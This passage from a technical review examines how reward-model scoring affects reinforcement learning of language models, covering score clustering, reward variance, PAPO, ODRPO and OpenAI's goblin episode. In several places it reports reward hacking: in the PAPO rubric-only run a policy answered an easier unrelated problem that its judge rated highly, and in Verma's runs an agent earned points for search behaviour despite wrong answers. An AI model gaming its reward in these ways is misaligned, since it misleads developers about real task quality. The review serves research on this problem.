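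The rule is also poor at detecting occasional failures, because a failed run increases the standard deviation. With Skywork V2 at the higher penalty, clustering lowered the average MATH score from 51.6 to 33.4, and the paper counts this as no difference. The figures are consistent with two normal runs near 50 and one near 1. At the low penalty, clustering lowered Skywork V2's result by 2.3 points, which is more than either standard deviation, but this doesn't count as a loss because the ranges overlap slightly. Overlapping ranges can also hide improvements, as they do for ArmoRM at the low penalty.

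Skywork V2's average MATH score fell at both penalties, so "maintains or improves" overstates its results. Three runs are too few to tell whether clustering caused the failed run. Of the eight MATH differences, only GRM's improvement at the low penalty is significant at the 5% level in a t-test that doesn't assume equal variances. ArmoRM's 24-point gain isn't significant because the raw runs varied so much.

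The paper attributes the two worst clustered results to policies that answered the worked examples in the MATH prompt instead of the actual problem that followed. Raw-score training led to the same failure. The largest differences in the table may therefore depend more on whether a policy responded to the right part of the prompt than on how well it does mathematics. A developer would still want to avoid such policies, but it is strange to attribute this failure to a preference among equally good answers.

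ArmoRM's figures also conflict with other figures in the paper. The paper lists clustered ArmoRM at the low penalty as one of its two failures, although a score of 38.0 with little variation doesn't look like a collapse. It also gives 34.8 as the average over all four reward models in that setting, but the other three scores would make the average 35.8 even if ArmoRM had scored zero. At the higher penalty, the reported averages imply that ArmoRM scored about 6 with raw scores and 34 with clustered ones, not 20.8 and 45.1. Both sets of figures show a large gain at the higher penalty, but its size is uncertain, and there may have been no gain at the low penalty.

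### Whether oversensitivity explains the gains

There is some evidence that clustering helps more when the reward model is more oversensitive. In the benchmark tests, ArmoRM's raw scores were the most oversensitive, followed by those of GRM, Skywork V1 and Skywork V2. Averaged over the individual MATH results, the gain from clustering followed the same order, from a large gain for ArmoRM to a loss for Skywork V2. But ArmoRM was also the worst of the four at separating correct from incorrect answers, followed by GRM. With only four reward models, the results can't show whether clustering helped by correcting oversensitivity or by making unreliable reward models less harmful in general.

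The KL penalty is another possible explanation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 with raw scores improved the MATH result by 3.9 points for Skywork V1, 1.5 for Skywork V2 and 9.0 for GRM. Clustering the scores with β at 0.01 changed the same results by 1.6, −2.3 and 6.4 points. With β at 0.05, clustering added less than a point for Skywork V1 and GRM. ArmoRM is the exception, since the higher penalty hardly helped it and clustering apparently did.

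This comparison raises the possibility that clustering works partly by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. When all eight responses share a cluster, their rewards don't move the policy and only the penalty acts. The comparison doesn't rule out the paper's explanation, because a higher penalty weakens every incentive in the scores, including those caused by oversensitivity. Comparing policies that had moved equally far from the starting model would help separate these effects. In the Gaussian model, raw and grouped scores gave nearly the same share of good responses once the distance was equal.

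Clustering also changes the gaps between unequal responses. Suppose a policy writes six correct answers that each score 11, a wrong answer that scores 0 and a line of gibberish that scores −40. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 0.46, −0.19 and −2.58. The gibberish inflates the standard deviation so much that training barely discourages the wrong answer. If clustering puts the responses in three groups, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the advantages become 0.54, −0.90 and −2.33. The wrong answer's negative advantage is now almost five times as large. This change occurs even though the example involves no oversensitivity, since the correct answers already had equal scores.

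A simple control would replace the raw scores with ranks without merging any. Ranks limit the influence of outliers but still separate equally good responses. If a policy trained on ranks did as well as one trained on clusters, lower oversensitivity wouldn't be the main reason for the gains. *Pref-GRPO* came close to this control in its image experiments by converting scores into win rates, which made the drift toward dark images much weaker. The runs with the four existing reward models compare clustering only with raw scores.

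Tied scores can also hinder training. *ReDit* (2025) reports that the discrete rewards developers use for reasoning tasks can make training slow and unstable, and that adding random noise to those rewards speeds it up. The noise gives different scores to equally correct answers, which is what clustering tries to prevent. Both findings can hold if the harm comes from consistent score gaps between equally good answers, since random noise mostly cancels out over many updates.

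Researchers could test this by shuffling the raw scores among the members of each cluster at every step. The scores would vary as much as before, but no feature would reliably earn a higher score. If policies trained on shuffled scores did as well as those trained on clustered scores, that would be strong evidence that consistent preferences among similar responses are the problem. *Discretizing Reward Models* acknowledges that clustering could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches.

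Every run in the paper started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used GRPO. Clustering might help less with Dr. GRPO or Proximal Policy Optimization, which don't amplify small score gaps as GRPO does. A stronger starting model would more often get all eight responses right, so clustering might help it more, but that is only a prediction from the formula.

### Running cost

Clustering needs extra passes, which reduced training speed from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute over six runs. At those speeds, going through 60,000 prompts once takes about 17.9 hours instead of 15.5. The speed varied by about 8 prompts per minute in both conditions, so the exact slowdown is uncertain.

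The extra time that clustering takes is worthwhile if it prevents a failed run. But raising the KL penalty takes no extra time, and it improved the MATH score more than clustering did for three of the four reward models. A developer would probably want to try several penalties first, then check whether clustering improves on the best one. The paper tested only two penalties, so it did not compare either method at its best setting.

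### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Discretizing Reward Models* gives sycophancy and references to goblins as examples of the harmful preferences that modern reward models pick up. The goblin example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

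OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The company then compared outputs that its models had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This is good evidence that a reward used to train a deployed system favored a superficial feature, and that the policy learned to produce it. As OpenAI points out, a single goblin can be harmless or even charming, so no individual response would have looked like a failure.

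The goblin example is weaker evidence of oversensitivity, because the responses may not have been equally good by the standard the reward was meant to measure. Playfulness was part of the goal, and a response with a goblin metaphor may well be more playful than one without. In that case, the higher score was correct, and the fault was that nothing penalized repeating the same joke across thousands of conversations. Raters could have tested this by comparing Nerdy responses with and without their creature words. If they had judged the two versions equally good, the higher scores for goblins would have been oversensitivity.

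OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the score differences. Clustering could have removed a small preference for goblins, but not a large one. OpenAI doesn't say what produced the reward either. It could have been a trained reward model or a language model with grading instructions.

Some of the spread had little to do with score gaps. Goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with them. Model outputs containing the creature words had also ended up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so a later model could learn to use those words without being rewarded for it.

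OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to limit its mentions of goblins.

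## When finer scores help, and what else predicts a good policy

A reward model's accuracy only moderately predicts how good a policy it will train. The size of its score gaps also matters, because a policy learns slowly when all its likely responses score about the same. Finer scores have helped when they tracked real differences in quality and applied only to responses that had already passed a reliable check. They have done harm when they were random or when wrong answers could also receive them.

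### Accuracy and policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how well accuracy predicts policy quality in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Nobody can measure the true utility of every response, so they used reward models as stand-ins for it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs.

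For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy on the original RewardBench and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the copy. For example, if training on the true measure raises the average true score by 2 points and training on the copy raises it by 1.5, the result is 75%. They did this with Proximal Policy Optimization without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

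Accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for Proximal Policy Optimization. Squaring these figures suggests that accuracy accounts for about 57% and 41% of the variation. The most accurate copy often failed to train the best policy. Its mean reciprocal rank under Proximal Policy Optimization was 0.52. A copy that always came first would score 1, and one that always came second would score 0.5. Choosing one of the nine copies at random would give about 0.31.

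This simulation can't show whether oversensitivity explains the rest of the variation. The true measure was a continuous score, so almost no two responses were equally good. Also, the ten reward models differed only in their label errors, while public reward models differ in many other ways.

Another result from Wen and colleagues supports finer scores more directly. They sorted responses by true score and checked which comparisons best predicted the policy's quality. Comparing middling responses with poor ones worked best for best-of-n sampling, while comparing top responses with middling ones worked best for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). They suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the policy ends up writing mostly high-ranking responses. If so, a reward model that only separates good responses from bad ones becomes less useful as training goes on.

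Testing more responses per prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same annotation budget. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise recommend many comparisons per reward model, using responses from various language models. They also recommend that the chosen and rejected responses differ as little as possible except in correctness.

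The boxed answers in the original RewardBench's math problems show why that advice matters. A preference for boxed answers would raise a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark, but in training it would lead the model to give different scores to two correct solutions that differ only in format.

Kim and colleagues judged benchmark designs by how well they predicted overoptimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. But the designs that predicted overoptimization extremely well were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

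### The case for reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Let V be the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

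The proof starts from an earlier finding that the gradient of the training objective shrinks as the variance does. A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher-order derivatives are small. The objective is therefore nearly flat around the starting policy, and training takes a long time to leave that region.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. A reward model could score three responses at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order, and the policy would still learn almost nothing. Another theorem shows that a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, but scores a single good response much higher than everything else, can raise the true reward far faster than an accurate one with such close scores, because the policy quickly learns to give that response. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter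 for every response, which no real language model has.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives one response a high score and all others the same low score. If the policy almost never writes the high-scoring response, its likely responses all score the same and training stalls. A policy that often writes that response would learn quickly from the same reward model.

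Razin and colleagues tested these ideas by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own responses. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM that ranks responses the same way but with smaller gaps between their rewards. The table shows some of these rewards after rescaling to a common range.

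| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imitations worked better than ArmoRM. With longer training, policies trained on an imitation stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

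After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from at most seven rewards, including one built to be accurate and uninformative, so the negative correlation for accuracy doesn't generalize, as the researchers acknowledge.

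They found that reward models with high accuracy only on other models' responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, but Wen and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the policy's own starting model. The two results may be compatible, because Wen and colleagues' ten reward models learned from the same responses, so their accuracy on different kinds of response was probably correlated.

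Low reward variance should slow training less with GRPO than with RLOO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. RLOO only compares each response's reward with the average of the others.

### Variance between equals

A reply to this argument is that only some of the variance helps. The variance of the scores for one prompt has two parts:

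$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\,|\,u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\,|\,u)\big]$$

The left part comes from differences between the average scores at each level of true utility u. The right part comes from score differences among equally good responses, so oversensitivity adds to it. The theorem uses the total of the two parts. It proves that training is slow when the total is small, but not that a large total makes training fast.

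A short calculation shows how the two parts differ. Suppose training moves the policy a small distance toward the KL-penalized optimum, by multiplying the probability of each response by exp(tr) for some small t and rescaling. True utility then rises by about t Cov(u, r), and the KL divergence from the starting model is about t²Var(r)/2. For a given small divergence K, the gain in true utility is therefore about

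$$\sqrt{2K}\;\mathrm{sd}(u)\;\mathrm{corr}(u, r)$$

Score differences among equally good responses don't change the covariance, but they increase the variance of the scores and so lower the correlation. In the Gaussian model with two equally common levels and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, these differences account for half the variance, and the correlation is 0.71. For the same small move away from the starting model, the policy then improves 71% as much as it would with unbiased scores.

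Variance in scores between equally good responses is wasteful but doesn't make the policy worse on average, as at the optimum in the Gaussian model. Razin and colleagues also observed that policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached the same true reward with less KL divergence, which fits the calculation too.

Their experiments can't separate the two parts because they used ArmoRM as the true reward, so every gap in ArmoRM's scores counted as a real difference in quality. But ArmoRM was the most oversensitive of the four reward models that *Discretizing Reward Models* tested. If a policy learned to name one Wimbledon champion over another because ArmoRM scored that name higher, that would count as an improvement in these experiments.

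A further experiment with public reward models shows that variance alone isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest increase in its own score, but it didn't produce the highest true reward because it was inaccurate.

A direct test would need a task with checkable answers and rewards designed for the purpose. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time, and researchers compare these three rewards:

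| Reward | Wrong answers | Right answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Biased | −0.45 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 0.16 |
| Stretched | 0 | 1.32 | 0.16 |

All three rewards rank every right answer above every wrong one. In the biased reward, an answer's position within its range would depend on something irrelevant that the policy can learn, such as length. If total variance determines how fast the policy improves, the biased and stretched rewards should work equally well, and better than the plain one. If only variance between levels helps, the biased reward should do no better than the plain one. The test would have to use RLOO or Dr. GRPO, since GRPO would give the plain and stretched rewards identical advantages. It should also measure the variety of the policy's answers, which the biased reward could reduce without affecting correctness.

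### Finer scores among correct answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *PAPO* that finer scores can help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 math problems using GRPO, with eight responses per problem and a pass-or-fail check of the final answer. Early in training, about 40% of the responses had an advantage of zero because their group was either all right or all wrong, and this later rose to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1090.

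To get more information from each group, they had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, compare each solution with a reference solution. It gave 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with minor errors or gaps and 0 for reasoning with fatal flaws.

Training collapsed when these rubric scores were the only reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, and then the responses became much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the rubric scores climbed to the maximum. In all three attempts at one hard number theory problem, the collapsed policy began sensibly, drifted into an easy, unrelated problem about vectors, and confidently answered that instead. Tan and colleagues think it had learned to fall back on tidy solutions that the judge scores highly.

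Their method, PAPO, uses rubric scores only to compare right answers with each other. It calculates the usual GRPO advantage from the pass-or-fail results, then calculates another from the rubric scores of the right answers alone, and adds the two:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{answer}} + A_i^{\text{reasoning}}$$

Wrong answers get zero for the reasoning part. The researchers also tried the simpler approach of multiplying the pass-or-fail result by the rubric score before applying GRPO. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, two right answers with a rubric score of 1 and two right answers with a rubric score of 0.5. The advantages are then:

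| Response | Multiplied scores | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, sound reasoning | 1.51 | 2 |
| Right, flawed reasoning | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1 |

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.7% for multiplied scores and 46.3% for pass-or-fail rewards. It beat the standard method in 28 of 30 comparisons across five language models and six benchmarks, each averaged over three runs. The share of responses with zero advantage stayed at about 44%.

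When every answer in a group is right, multiplying the rubric scores by 1 changes nothing, so multiplied scores and PAPO give identical advantages. The difference in their results must come from mixed groups, where PAPO gives reasoning more weight, or from variation between runs. The researchers are therefore partly wrong to attribute the weak result with multiplied scores to groups of right answers whose similar rubric scores leave their advantages near zero.

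PAPO counts against the case for grouping scores only if all right answers are equally good. A careful derivation is better than a lucky guess even when both reach the right answer, so true utility for this task has more levels than the answer check's pass and fail. The rubric seems to identify those levels fairly well. Tan and colleagues had three people rate 500 solutions with it, and on the 332 with right answers, the judge's score matched the majority rating 94.6% of the time.

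The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the judge's specificity and discriminative ability at zero tolerance. When two of these solutions had the same human rating, the judge gave them the same score about 94% of the time. When the ratings differed, it scored the better solution higher about 87% of the time. These pairs compare solutions to different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the much lower specificities on the Ties prompts. Still, this judge shows little sign of oversensitivity.

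PAPO would be much riskier with a less reliable judge. Suppose seven of eight answers are right, and the judge gives six of them a 1 and the other a 0.5. The right answer that scored 0.5 gets a total advantage of −2.07, compared with −2.65 for the wrong answer. If the judge deducted that half point for no good reason, training would discourage a good solution almost as strongly as a wrong one. Tan and colleagues haven't tested PAPO with learned reward models, whose continuous scores would differ for nearly every pair of right answers.

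A finer rubric did work better in one run. Using five levels and a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the OlympiadBench result from 51.3% to 54.7%. The rubric and the judge changed together, so either could explain the gain.

### Random and length-based scores

The same study also tested whether any score difference among right answers would help. The researchers kept PAPO's method but replaced the rubric scores with random numbers or with the length of the response. These are the OlympiadBench results from one matched run each:

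| Extra score | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard GRPO) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric, right answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels, right answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels, right answers only | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

This is the closest evidence on whether score variance between equally good answers helps. Random scores almost always differ within a group of several right answers, whereas the judge gave most right answers full marks. The random scores must therefore have created differences in more groups than the rubric did, yet they made the policy worse than using no extra score. More variance among right answers helped only when it reflected the quality of the reasoning.

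The run that rewarded length among right answers ended with accuracy 2 or 3 points higher than the runs with random scores, though it should have ended lower if consistent gaps do more lasting damage than random noise. Longer solutions may have been better up to a point, which would explain why accuracy first rose to 47.0%. The random scores also added a great deal of noise, because PAPO gives them the same weight as correctness. *ReDit*, which found that noise speeds up training, instead added it to the reward before normalization. With only one run per condition, the difference between length and random scores could be chance.

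### Extra points for wrong answers

Rewarding length did far more damage when wrong answers could earn the reward. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in an agent that searches for medical information. The developers first added a small reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer. Formatting improved steadily, but correctness went up and down without a clear trend. When they gave the formatting reward only to correct answers, both improved.

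*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a larger failure with a general question-answering agent. The main reward was an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added a reward for basing the answer on retrieved text and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The agent gave exactly the right answer 26.8% of the time at about step 500 but only 19.9% of the time by step 1000, although the training reward looked good at about 0.50.

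This problem is misranking rather than oversensitivity, and continuous scores as such didn't cause it. The agent could earn points for good search behavior even when its answer was wrong, so a wrong answer could outscore a better one. The continuous F1 score wasn't enough by itself, though, because an agent trained on it alone made too many tool calls and collapsed.

Verma fixed the reward by multiplying the extra terms by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. This factor is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Both this method and PAPO make finer distinctions count mainly among answers that are already good, but only Verma's phases them in gradually, so a nearly correct answer still earns some reward for good behavior.

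The size of the decline is uncertain. Two evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. They differ by 7.7 points, more than the reported drop of 6.9 points. The book reports this conflict but does not resolve it.

### Training graders to avoid ties

Developers who see ties as lost information sometimes train reward models to avoid them. *IRPM* trains a language model to critique a response and then score it. For each labeled pair, it samples several scores for the chosen response and several for the rejected one. In one version, the reward for each of the chosen response's scores is the share of the rejected response's scores that it exceeds, so ties add nothing. Another version, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, gives half a point for a tie and always gives more as the chosen response's lead widens.

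The training data makes this pressure stronger. The annotators recorded how much better one response was than the other, and the developers removed the pairs with the weakest preferences to improve training. This filter and a length limit reduced more than 40,000 pairs to about 21,000. The grader was therefore trained on few pairs of similar quality, and nothing in its training encouraged it to give two responses the same score.

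*IRPM* beat earlier graders that score one response at a time by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks. It also reports better policies than those trained with graders that compare responses in pairs, using much less computation. These results are some evidence that a grader trained to avoid ties can still produce a good policy. But the policies' gains could come from the critiques, the averaging of several scores or the better rankings, and the benchmarks don't measure how the grader scores equally good responses.

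### Noisy grades as a series of tests

Fine grades can also be useful if the training algorithm handles their errors carefully. Patel and colleagues propose ODRPO for judges that give noisy grades from 1 to 10. It treats each grade as the result of a series of pass-or-fail tests: whether the response earned at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. It calculates an advantage for each test and adds them up:

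$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_i \ge k] - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[r_i \ge k]$ is 1 if response *i* has a grade of at least *k* and 0 otherwise, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values across the group, and $w_k$ is a weight. The weight is larger for higher grades and for grades that about half of the responses reach.

Suppose a judge gives three responses an 8 and five a 7. GRPO's advantages are 1.29 for each 8 and −0.77 for each 7. If the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a 2, the standard deviation grows, and the advantages become 0.67 for an 8, 0.13 for a 7 and −2.56 for the 2. That one bad grade turns the advantage of the other four 7s from negative to positive and shrinks the gap between an 8 and a 7 from 2.07 to 0.54. In ODRPO, the "at least 8" test still has three passes and five failures, so its contribution doesn't change.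 The bad grade affects only the "at least 3" through "at least 7" tests.

This protects the difference between an 8 and a 7, whether or not that difference is real. If all eight responses have a grade of 7 or 8, only one test separates them, and ODRPO without weights gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO. If those responses are equally good, training still pushes the policy toward the 8s at full strength. ODRPO therefore reduces the damage from occasional bad grades but doesn't reduce oversensitivity.

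Patel and colleagues trained two language models and tested them on factual accuracy, general chat and instruction following. ODRPO raised the average over the three benchmarks modestly, by 1.2% to 3.3% of the baseline score. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 14.8%, when factual accuracy rose from 0.142 to 0.163. In that setting, instruction following fell slightly, from 0.661 to 0.644. All of these are single figures without error bars.

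They also compared ODRPO with asking the judge several times, a remedy that takes more compute. The baseline in these runs was MaxRL, which divides by the mean of the group's rewards instead of the standard deviation. Taking the most common of 16 grades raised MaxRL's win rate against the untrained model from 53.2% to 54.6%. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one grade per response and 59.8% with the most common of 32. Repeated grading should remove much of the random error, so its small effect on MaxRL suggests that noise held the baseline back less than the way it turned grades into advantages.
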